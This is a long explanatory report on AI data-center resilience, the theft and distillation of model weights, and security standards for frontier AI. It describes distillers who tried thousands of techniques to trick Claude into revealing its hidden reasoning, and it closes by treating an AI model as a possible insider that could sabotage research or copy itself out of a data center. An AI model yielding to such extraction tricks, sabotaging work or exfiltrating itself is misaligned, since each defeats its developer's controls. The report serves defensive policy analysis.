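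Iran gave a military reason for the attacks. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quoted Iran's Fars News Agency as saying that the Bahrain strike was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps also said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the U.S. military. Kahn reported that the U.S. military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence functions. Amazon declined to comment on the Iranian claim, and as of Kahn's March 9 article, it was not publicly known whether the strikes had affected any military computing.

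The Guards later claimed more than anyone confirmed. On April 2 they said they had hit an Oracle data center in Dubai and Amazon's in Bahrain, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). In July they said they had "attacked and destroyed" the central infrastructure of Amazon's Bahrain site, but w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* reported no confirmation on Amazon's status page. Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had already been out of service since April.

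Chan contrasts the local effects of the strikes with earlier AWS software failures that disrupted services around the world. Software failures also usually end the same day, while physical damage can last for months. On November 11, for example, a fault in an internal system disrupted one of Amazon's Tokyo zones, and engineers fixed it in less than six hours without losing any running servers.

### What a site depends on

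Electricity reaches a large data center at high voltage through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Few factories can make large transformers, and they build them to order. In 2024 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the U.S. president, put delivery times at 80 to 210 weeks. A site that loses its only transformer could be offline until a replacement arrives. A spare costs several million dollars, little compared with the billions of dollars' worth of accelerators it serves, but it must match the site's voltages and connections.

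Data centers can lose power even when their substations are undamaged if the grid runs short of electricity. In December 2025 PJM, the grid operator whose territory includes Virginia and Pennsylvania, failed for the first time to secure enough committed supply. It fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of the reserves it needs for 2027 and 2028, according to the American Security Project. Data centers account for about 97 percent of the projected growth in demand there, and a shortage would affect many of them at once.

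When the grid fails, batteries carry the load for several minutes while diesel generators start. The Uptime Institute's rating standard requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators store enough to run for a day or two before they need deliveries. Generators burn roughly seven gallons an hour for every 100 kilowatts, so a one-gigawatt campus would need about 1.7 million gallons a day, or nearly 190 tanker trucks. In a regional disaster, hospitals and telephone companies would want the same trucks. The expense of backup power is easier to justify for computers that answer a hospital's requests than for a training run that can resume from a checkpoint.

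Governments have also begun to count on these generators. Before Winter Storm Fern in early 2026, the energy secretary asked grid operators to be ready to use backup generators at data centers and other industrial sites as a last resort against blackouts, and several operators obtained orders allowing it, according to the Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future*. This may keep homes heated, but a data center that burns fuel for the grid early in a storm has less left for its own emergency.

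Nearly all the electricity an accelerator uses becomes heat, and AI servers shut down within minutes without cooling. Many cooling systems need water. The American Security Project reports that a medium-sized data center uses about 110 million gallons a year for cooling and that a large one can use up to five million gallons a day. The water often comes from a small municipal utility or rural cooperative with hardly any IT staff. In 2023, Iranian hackers forced a Pennsylvania water authority to switch to manual operation.

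Industrial control systems run a data center's pumps, cooling equipment and power distribution. An intruder who takes them over can shut down the data center without breaching its servers. CISA's testers have repeatedly found exploitable weaknesses in industrial control systems at infrastructure companies.

Fiber-optic cables link the site to exchange points, the buildings where networks exchange traffic. Contracts with two carriers don't guarantee two routes, because carriers often lay their cables in the same conduit. Crews can usually fix a cut cable on land within a day or so. Repairing a submarine cable requires a ship and often takes weeks, or longer in a war zone. Kahn reported that seventeen submarine cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. Moving a bank's software from Dubai to Frankfurt helps only if the bank's branches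 can still connect to Frankfurt.

Data centers can also destabilize the grid that powers them. Grid operators must constantly match supply to demand. If a large load suddenly disappears, voltage and frequency rise, and generators may shut down to avoid damage, which can spread the disturbance. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Virginia led data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts to switch to their backup systems at nearly the same time. The grid stayed up, but its operators had not expected to lose so much load at once.

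The American Security Project warns that attackers could cause swings in power demand of more than 100 megawatts at a single facility by manipulating how it schedules its work. It also reports that data centers have disconnected unexpectedly from the eastern and Texas grids, leading engineers to change how they model and monitor large loads. The problem will grow as data centers use more electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that they could use 11.8 percent of U.S. electricity by the end of the decade, within a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent, according to the Department of Energy.

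Part of the solution is to set equipment to tolerate brief power disturbances and to reconnect sites to the grid gradually. Data center owners have a reason to resist, because switching to batteries at the first disturbance is safest for their own servers.

### Three sites and a shared cause

Suppose a service can run from any of three sites, and each site has a 1 percent chance of a long outage in a given year. If the outages are independent, the chance that all three sites fail in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Even then, the service would keep running if the outages came months apart.

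Now suppose half of each site's risk comes from a cause that all three share, such as a war or a faulty software update. In any year, this cause has a 0.5 percent chance of taking out all the sites together. The other half of the risk is still independent, and the chance of three separate failures is only about one in eight million. The total chance of losing all three sites is therefore about 0.5 percent a year, or about once in 200 years, which is some 5,000 times higher than one in a million.

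Reliability engineers call the shared portion of the risk the beta factor, written β. If each of *n* sites has a yearly outage risk *p*, the chance of losing them all is approximately β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ. Adding sites shrinks only the second term:

| Sites | All fail, independent causes | All fail, half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | About 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | About 0.5% |
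| 4 | 0.000001% | About 0.5% |

If half the risk to each site comes from events that would hit every site at once, a second site halves the risk of losing them all, and further sites add almost no protection. With three sites, cutting that shared portion from half to a tenth would lower the risk of losing all three to about 0.1 percent. One half is an assumption, and the true portion can change suddenly. Amazon's zones in Bahrain were far enough apart to survive a fire or a local power failure, but war threatened all of them.

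### What each kind of backup costs

Putting sites hundreds of miles apart protects against fires, storms and most local conflicts, but not against a configuration error that the provider copies to every site or a failure in a login system they all share. The amount of extra capacity needed depends on how the owner divides the work. Two sites that can each carry the full load require 100 percent extra capacity. Three sites that can each carry half the load require only 50 percent extra and can lose one without cutting service, but if two fail, the remaining site can carry only half the load. The owner also has to keep copying data between the sites and protect the model weights at each one.

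Laws can prevent organizations from spreading their data across countries. The UAE's central bank required financial institutions to keep customer and transaction data within the country, which left banks exposed to any danger that threatened the whole country. After the strikes, it gave them "temporary relief" to host some data abroad, The National reported. Before a war begins, a regulator could approve an emergency copy in a friendly country, though that country's courts or police might then be able to access the data.

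A distant site is useful only if it has spare capacity. Hours after the first strike, AWS warned customers moving into the surviving UAE zones that they might wait longer than usual for servers or have to accept a different type. It later restricted new launches in the region. Spare capacity is scarce in the United States too. The American Security Project puts data center availability at about 1 percent and says an estimated 60 percent of the capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026. Customers who need capacity in an emergency therefore have to reserve it in advance.

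Reserved accelerators are expensive to leave idle, especially during a chip shortage. A developer can lower the cost by using its reserve for training runs and experiments that can be paused in an emergency. This works if the machines can run the customer-facing model and already store its weights. Outside customers can pay for priority instead, but a provider that sells the same reserve to many customers will be unable to serve most of them if they all need it on the same day.

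Federal rules require cloud companies that run the government's high-impact systems to maintain enough redundancy to meet set recovery goals. The American Security Project notes that these rules don't cover commercial AI data centers serving private hospitals or utilities. The group says closing the gaps would take at least $500 billion more investment in computing by 2030, plus $2 billion for cyber and physical defenses. The larger figure appears to cover growing demand as well as backup, so it's a poor estimate of the cost of redundancy alone.

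A company can also arrange to switch to another AI provider. This covers failures that a distant backup site can't fix, such as a provider's bad software update or a suspended account. The company has to pay for two contracts and two security reviews, and keep testing its software with both models, which will answer some questions differently. Both providers may still fail at once, because they can rent space from the same cloud company. Rival clouds can also fail together. In July 2022, as temperatures in London passed 40 degrees Celsius, cooling systems failed at both Google and Oracle data centers there. A customer using one as the backup for the other in London could have lost both.

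Falling back to a smaller model removes more of these shared causes. A hospital could keep an open-weight model with 30 billion weights on its own server. The weights, about 60 gigabytes, fit in the memory of a single data-center accelerator, which costs tens of thousands of dollars. As long as the hospital had power, the model would keep working without the cloud region, the outside fiber or the AI vendor. It would do worse on difficult work, so the hospital might use it to transcribe notes and summarize records while radiologists read the scans themselves. Staff would have to test the model on each task beforehand and practice the switch, and their time could eventually cost more than the server.

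## Model weights and the five security levels

Every backup site for a proprietary model holds a copy of its weights, and a thief needs only one copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that describe what it would take to stop thieves ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. Google and Anthropic both refer to these levels in their safety policies.

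### Costly to make, cheap to copy

RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Reproducing such a model requires accelerators, training data and know-how, but someone who steals the finished weights needs only hardware to run them and the model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations into which the weights fit. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND puts the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

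Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many employees have to know it. Much of the training data comes from public websites. But the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and few employees need to read the whole file.

Developers can't undo a leak of model weights. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. According to RAND, one of these leaks, and arguably both, permanently released a model that was among the best of its time. Both files seem to have come from people with legitimate access, so better protection against hackers would not have helped.

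### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND interviewed 32 specialists, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government security experts. With their help, it listed 38 ways to reach a model's weights and scored how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. It then assigned each defense to the lowest security level whose attackers could realistically carry out the attack it protects against.

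The 38 attacks fall into nine categories. Four cover ordinary digital intrusion and account for only 15 of the attacks: running unauthorized code, abusing other people's logins, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and entry to isolated networks, physical break-ins, compromised suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people inside the company. The physical category includes armed break-ins and military takeover. RAND warns that strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, so a developer with excellent software security could still lose its weights to a bribed technician.

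| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tightly restricted access, interfaces that hinder copying, two independent layers of defense |
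| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, hardware and software from extremely reliable sources, eight independent layers |

A company can reach SL1 largely by using a modern cloud provider and configuring it strictly. SL2 requires industry best practices everywhere, with no forgotten servers or weak passwords. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

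At SL3, a company assumes that an attacker already has some access. Employees can work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company also monitors its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

At SL4, the developer no longer relies on ordinary software at the most important points and builds the protection into hardware. One method is confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the machine's administrators can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it, though in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for production use.

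Another SL4 measure limits how fast data can leave. Suppose a group of servers writes 25,000 tokens a second for its customers, or about 100 kilobytes a second at four bytes per token. If hardware capped the group's outgoing traffic at that rate, a thief would need about 230 days to extract a two-terabyte file, and would crowd out customers in the meantime. But a large developer may run hundreds of such groups, and a thief who took a different part of the file from each of 100 groups would need only a little over two days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these caps. Some thought them extremely useful, while others expected them to fail against attackers and hurt legitimate users. Anthropic adopted an early version in May 2025.

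RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The hardest part is serving the public, because the model has to answer requests from the internet while SL5 requires weights to stay on a network with no outside connection. RAND exempted models in production from that isolation and called for new hardware to protect them. The later SL5 Standard and designs for secure inference address this problem.

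The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some believed the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously slow a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. The levels are therefore best read as informed but untested estimates of what each attacker would find difficult.

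### Ideas are harder to contain than files

A rival could also steal what a developer knows about building models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., July 2026) extended RAND's scheme to this knowledge. These "algorithmic insights" include new architectures and training methods, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and ways to run it more cheaply. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so the same hardware became almost three times as productive each year.

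The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, shows why research insights are hard to protect. It was worth a great deal, yet a researcher could have explained the central idea over dinner. Experts at the workshop behind the study said that such an insight could leak through an overheard phone call. A cap on outgoing data doesn't stop leaks through conversation. The same idea may also be in code or a slide deck, and everyone who worked on it may know it.

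Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attacks in nine categories and define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. The experts rated attacks through people as highly feasible even for the weakest class. The main defense is compartmentalization, in which each employee learns only the parts of an idea that the job requires, so few people or computers hold all of it. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly good corporate practice, which, according to the study, most frontier developers may already follow. ISL3 adds formal classification of information and a program to detect insider threats. At ISL4 and ISL5, researchers might work in shielded rooms, undergo government-style vetting and accept limits on travel and on whom they talk to.

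Those restrictions could slow the research they protect. Physicists at weapons laboratories expect them, but AI researchers often change employers and publish some of their work, and many would leave. The study does not specify which ideas should be restricted, and it allows a company to aim for SL4 on its weights while staying at ISL2 on its know-how.

Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately. A stolen training method is useful only to someone with accelerators and skilled engineers, but it can improve every model they build afterward. A well-funded rival might therefore prefer the method, while a criminal group would want the weights.

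People have already stolen technical knowledge from AI companies. In 2023 a hacker broke into an internal messaging forum at OpenAI and took details from employees' discussions of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where it builds its models. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about Google's AI chips and data center software while he worked with Chinese companies, and a jury later convicted him.

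### What the developers have promised

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. According to a review in the Frontier Risk newsletter, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the framework sets a standard for misuse risks called Security Level 2+, which is RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND assigns roughly these attackers to SL3. The standard doesn't extend to the state hacking groups at SL4.

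Anthropic's older policy tied each level of model capability to required security measures, and the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put them in place in time. Version 3, released in February 2026, dropped that approach for some measures, including RAND-level security. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, Anthropic now argues that some of the old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company kept its existing ASL-3 protections and extended them to insider threats. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry include SL4.

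Anthropic's argument for waiting is plausible, since SL4 costs money and slows researchers down. But every developer can make the same argument, which is a reason for a common rule. So far the government has relied on cooperation. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the defense secretary and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), among others, to develop protocols against theft with "willing private-sector companies," according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

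A published security target is also little evidence of the security a company has achieved. The Frontier Risk review criticizes Google's framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external review of its risk reports, but even a good reviewer can't easily tell whether a defense would withstand an attack by an intelligence agency. The developers have so far committed mainly to defending against criminals and insiders, although the arguments for treating weights as a national asset are mostly about China.

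### Distillation: the weights never leave

Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same without breaking in, by sending many prompts as a customer and training its own model on the answers. Most of the defenses from SL1 to SL5 are irrelevant here, because the company is selling the answers.

The most valuable answers include the model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before the final answer. A student model can learn how to solve a hard problem more directly from these steps than from the final answer alone.

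RAND did include distillation among its 38 attacks, and SL3 limits how many requests one login can make. Distillers get around such limits by using many logins. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which Anthropic published in February, describes resellers that spread requests across fake accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Earlier in February, OpenAI had told American lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on OpenAI's models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

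By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives these totals for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
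| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The other two used quieter methods. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' apps. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to record its customers' prompts and the American models' responses. Moonshot went further and passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's replies as if its Kimi model had written them, and kept at least some for training. One of those customers, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analyzing surveillance footage from Chengdu and unknowingly sent that work to an American company.

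Some of this is plainly fraud, such as opening accounts with stolen credit cards. But breaking a company's terms of service is normally a contract matter, and training on another model's outputs is common in the industry. Fortune (2026) placed Anthropic's February accusations within a long-running debate over the line between fraud and standard practice.

### How much does it help the distillers?

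Most of the public evidence on distillation comes from companies that say they were victims of it and that have a commercial interest in restricting their rivals. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favors sanctions against the distillers, conceded this spring that the public record didn't show how central distillation was to any particular Chinese developer.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI gave a much stronger answer in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies may know this from intelligence they can't publish, but their main public argument is the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Some details are also doubtful. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet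 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although neither was publicly available before August 2025.

A rough calculation suggests that distilled answers can't supply most of the training data for a model trained at the scale of DeepSeek's V3. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 150 billion, or roughly 1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V3. Distilled answers are most useful after this initial training, when a developer teaches the model to reason, write software and use tools. That stage largely determines how good the model seems to its users, so a small amount of data can matter a lot. Anthropic reports significant gains in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

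The distiller still needs a strong base model and the accelerators to train it. Anthropic therefore argues that export controls on chips also limit distillation. In November, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) described the opposite concern, that distillation weakens those controls by letting Chinese developers draw on capabilities American companies have already paid for. Both can be true, because distillation reduces the computing a rival needs but does not eliminate it.

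Distillation is also a safety problem because the student model learns the teacher's abilities but is unlikely to keep the teacher's refusals to help with, say, a biological weapon. Anthropic found that a distilled model could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges hardly touched on those subjects.

### NSTM-4 and the countermeasures

In a White House memorandum of April 23, 2026, known as NSTM-4, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that foreign entities based mainly in China were "leveraging tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection," as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Under the memorandum, the government will tell American AI companies what it knows about the campaigns, help them coordinate with one another, develop best practices with them, and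 "explore" ways to hold the foreign companies accountable.

If OpenAI bans a network of fake accounts, it would help Anthropic to know which accounts, but competitors that exchange information risk breaking antitrust law. Just Security reports that this legal uncertainty has limited what they share, and it proposes that the antitrust authorities issue a statement like their 2014 one on cybersecurity. In April, a House committee approved a bill that would publicly list the distillers and authorize sanctions. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any company on its export blacklist over distillation.

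The developers have done more themselves. Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill, and tries to trace them to a company so it can ban the whole network of accounts. It can require suspicious users to prove their identity. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes transcripts less useful for training. Distillers responded by tricking Claude into revealing the full text. One tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Anthropic has since stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning.

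NSA, CISA and the FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that the stolen data trains a worse model. This could work well against a distiller who doesn't notice. But a developer that mistakes an ordinary customer, such as a hospital or a bank, for a distiller would secretly give that customer degraded answers.

None of this stops a company from buying conversations that real users have already had. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes direct attacks as comparatively simple to block and the use of purchased conversations as much harder. In the second case, the developer sees only a normal customer asking normal questions.

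The defenses seem to slow the distillers. Zhipu gave up on copying the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to models with weaker safeguards. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with Zhipu's plans, who said in November that better defenses against distillation had helped delay its next flagship, GLM-5.5. The company had planned to release it that month, and new American limits on overseas computing could push it into 2027. This account comes from one anonymous source and describes a delay of months.

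### Does guarding the weights preserve a lead?

American officials and developers often justify weight security as a way to keep the country ahead. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, according to another article in Just Security. If that gap holds, a thief who takes a model's weights on the day of its release gains about seven months, and one who takes them three months later gains about four. About seven months after release, guarding the weights no longer helps preserve the lead, because a Chinese developer will have a model about as good, and several Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download.

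The calculation changes for an unreleased model. If a company uses a new model internally for six months before selling it, a thief who copies the weights at the start gains about 13 months. Outsiders also can't distill the model, because they can't query it. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill its Mythos 5 model, which isn't available to the general public. Rivals would catch up with such a model mainly by stealing the weights or the know-how, so SL4 and SL5 would do the most to preserve a lead in this case.

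Supporters of strong security can object that the seven-month gap exists partly because American weights have been hard to steal, and that it might vanish if theft became routine. The objection is fair, but the data can't show how much the security of weights contributes, because the average gap also reflects other factors. Distillation may have narrowed it, while limited access to chips has probably widened it.

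Even a perfect copy of a model's weights wouldn't make two countries equal in AI. The United States had about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14 percent, according to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited in the same article. A country with stolen weights and few accelerators could run the model for a hacking unit or a weapons laboratory, but it would struggle to serve a whole economy. It would also have to steal again when the next model came out. The case for guarding weights is therefore stronger for preventing particular dangerous uses than for protecting a general economic lead.

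Rivals also make progress independently. On November 23, with GLM-5.5 behind schedule, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others roughly three to four times that size. Z.AI's earlier models had learned partly from Claude, but American developers can't prevent a design improvement in Beijing by securing their own weights.

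## Security standards for AI data centers

RAND's five levels describe which attackers a developer should be able to stop, but they don't specify how to build a data center that can stop them. Data centers already follow well-established security standards, but these may not be enough. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) compares the most widely used standards with the layout of a data center that a single company owns and uses only to train frontier models.

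The foundation, a technology policy think tank, surveyed NIST's SP 800-53, SP 800-171, Cybersecurity Framework and AI Risk Management Framework, along with ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. SP 800-53 is a large catalog of specific security measures, known as controls, while an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that a company runs a working process for finding and managing security risks. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on whether a service company's controls meet a set of general criteria. A developer could hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a clean SOC 2 report without having done anything to secure the connections between its accelerators.

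The foundation concluded that these standards work well in the settings they were written for, which did not include AI training. NIST staff members Guo and Tomlinson (2026) reached a similar conclusion in July, writing in the draft publication *AI Data Center Security Analysis* that AI data centers lack established security standards, guidelines and best practices of their own.

### What ordinary standards miss

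Ordinary network defenses concentrate on the boundary, where a firewall inspects whatever enters or leaves, and use more firewalls to divide the inside into segments. In a training cluster, most traffic never crosses the boundary, because thousands of accelerators constantly send one another their adjustments to the model. Nvidia rates the links between one Blackwell accelerator and the others in its rack at 1.8 terabytes (14.4 terabits) a second. At full speed, a single accelerator would exceed the capacity of fourteen firewalls, even if each could inspect a terabit a second. The accelerators also wait for one another at every step, so a delay anywhere slows the whole run. The traffic consists of long streams of numbers, with nothing resembling the malicious files that firewalls are designed to recognize.

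Operators start, update and supervise all these machines through a separate set of systems called the management plane. Each server has a baseboard management controller, a small processor that works even when the server's operating system is off. An administrator or an intruder can use it to restart the machine, change its startup settings or install new firmware. Guo and Tomlinson list leaked passwords, insecure remote interfaces and ways to jump from the controller to the server as risks. An intruder who took over the tools that run all the controllers could reach every server in the cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation therefore wants operators to treat the management network as "Tier-0", the class of systems that control all the others.

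Firmware is the built-in software that runs a component before the operating system starts. Accelerators, network cards, switches and storage controllers all have it. Altered firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. So few companies make the main AI components that buyers have little leverage to demand changes, which makes the usual advice to vet suppliers carefully less useful.

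Checkpoints let a developer recover from failures, but each one is also a portable copy of the model. A thief who can't reach the accelerators may find a recent checkpoint in a storage system with weaker protection. A saboteur could alter a checkpoint so that the developer's recovery software loads the altered model after the next failure. Existing standards include plenty of guidance on backups and access rights, but they don't identify which files need such careful protection.

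Attacks are also harder to detect in an AI data center than in an office network. Monitoring tools built for offices can't keep up with a cluster's traffic, and faults are so common that they can hide an attack. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in these data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. Some defective chips also pass the factory's tests and then produce wrong answers without warning, which could look like sabotage or hide it. A security team that suspects a break-in has to decide whether to stop a run that costs millions of dollars a day, whereas office standards assume that isolating a suspicious machine is cheap. The foundation recommends that developers agree on names for AI-specific incidents, such as checkpoint poisoning, and write a response plan for each.

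Electronic equipment leaks information through radio waves and small changes in its power use. A spy with a good antenna can sometimes reconstruct what a machine is processing. Governments shield equipment that handles classified information against this, but commercial data center standards rarely require enough shielding to stop a capable state.

The foundation studied the simplest case, with one owner and one user, but many developers rent their accelerators. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in shared data centers. Users want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to guard against both. If the operator doesn't clear an accelerator's memory between customers, for example, the next customer may be able to read what the last one left there.

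### Filling in the blanks

Both the foundation and NIST prefer to adapt SP 800-53, through a document called an overlay, instead of writing a new standard. Many SP 800-53 controls contain blanks for each organization to fill in, such as how often to run a test. An overlay selects the controls that matter for a particular use, fills in the blanks and adds guidance. NIST also allows an overlay to modify a control where necessary.

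The most ambitious example for AI is the overlay by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. One of its controls, IA-3, concerns how machines identify themselves. This is how it changes:

| Part of IA-3 | NIST's catalog | SL5 Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Which devices must identify themselves | The organization decides | AI accelerators with access to the protected weights |
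| Before which kinds of connection | The organization picks from local, remote and network | All three |
| How they do it | Network addresses or an ordinary login system will do | A cryptographic key built into the chip |

An office could satisfy the original version of IA-3 by checking that each laptop on its network is on a list. The tailored version requires a feature that the chip's designer has to include years before delivery.

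An overlay suits companies that already follow SP 800-53, since it lists only what they need to add. But it also keeps the catalog's structure, which has no place for some data center requirements. Thiergart and colleagues had to put their construction rules in a separate chapter because SP 800-53 has no direct equivalent.

### NIST's overlays are late

NIST began its own series, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, with a concept paper in August 2025. In January, NIST (2026) outlined five volumes: an introduction, then one each on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. It scheduled drafts of the first two volumes for release by the end of June 2026 and hoped to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

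The drafts had not appeared by late October, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The project was renamed because an executive order of September 29 directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

The January outline also focuses on systems very different from a frontier training cluster. Its two examples are software that predicts when machinery will break down and software that screens job applicants. NIST assumes that users already have the controls in place for moderate-impact systems, where a breach would do serious but not catastrophic harm. The Foundation for American Innovation would start from the stricter high-impact set. The volume for AI developers should be more relevant, but it comes fourth. NIST wants that volume to connect the catalog to its earlier advice on protecting weights and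 other parts of a model.

A second project, the Cyber AI Profile, is more general. It applies the Cybersecurity Framework, which lists the results a security program should achieve without prescribing methods. The preliminary draft covers protecting AI systems (Secure), using AI for defense (Defend), and resisting attacks that use AI (Thwart). Comments closed on January 30, 2026, and NIST held three online working sessions in April and May. The project, which NIST now calls the *Cyber SI Profile*, is still at the "Reviewing Comments" stage. A security chief could use the profile to find gaps in a company's security program, but it is too general to guide the design of a computing cluster.

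The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, and NIST held a workshop on them this summer, on July 22 and 23. Guo and Tomlinson's draft followed on July 27, with comments due by September 25. The draft identifies threats and suggests remedies but sets no requirements. It also leaves out the building, power, cooling, staff and supply chain, some of which NIST is studying separately. Guo and Tomlinson plan to build on an overlay NIST has already written for scientific supercomputers, so the eventual federal guidance for AI data centers will probably also be an overlay.

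### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, set out to show what SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, would require in practice. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI took part, as did a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, though being listed in the acknowledgments doesn't imply endorsement. The task force released the first version of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), version 0.1, in March 2026 and updated the web edition on June 4 without changing the version number.

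Version 0.1 covers only what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding they need it.

Thiergart and colleagues consider an attacker resembling an organization of 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of anything public. It has years to work, a budget of up to $1 billion, and the access to foreign systems that its government has built up over decades. Its main target is a developer close to automating AI research. At that point, they argue, more of a model's value comes from doing research inside the company than from answering customers. OpenAI has announced that it expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

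An attacker may want to steal weights or research, or to poison what goes into a model. The authors also treat an AI model as a possible insider threat, since it could sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the data center. Many of the same defenses would help against such a model, but version 0.1 has none aimed specifically at it.

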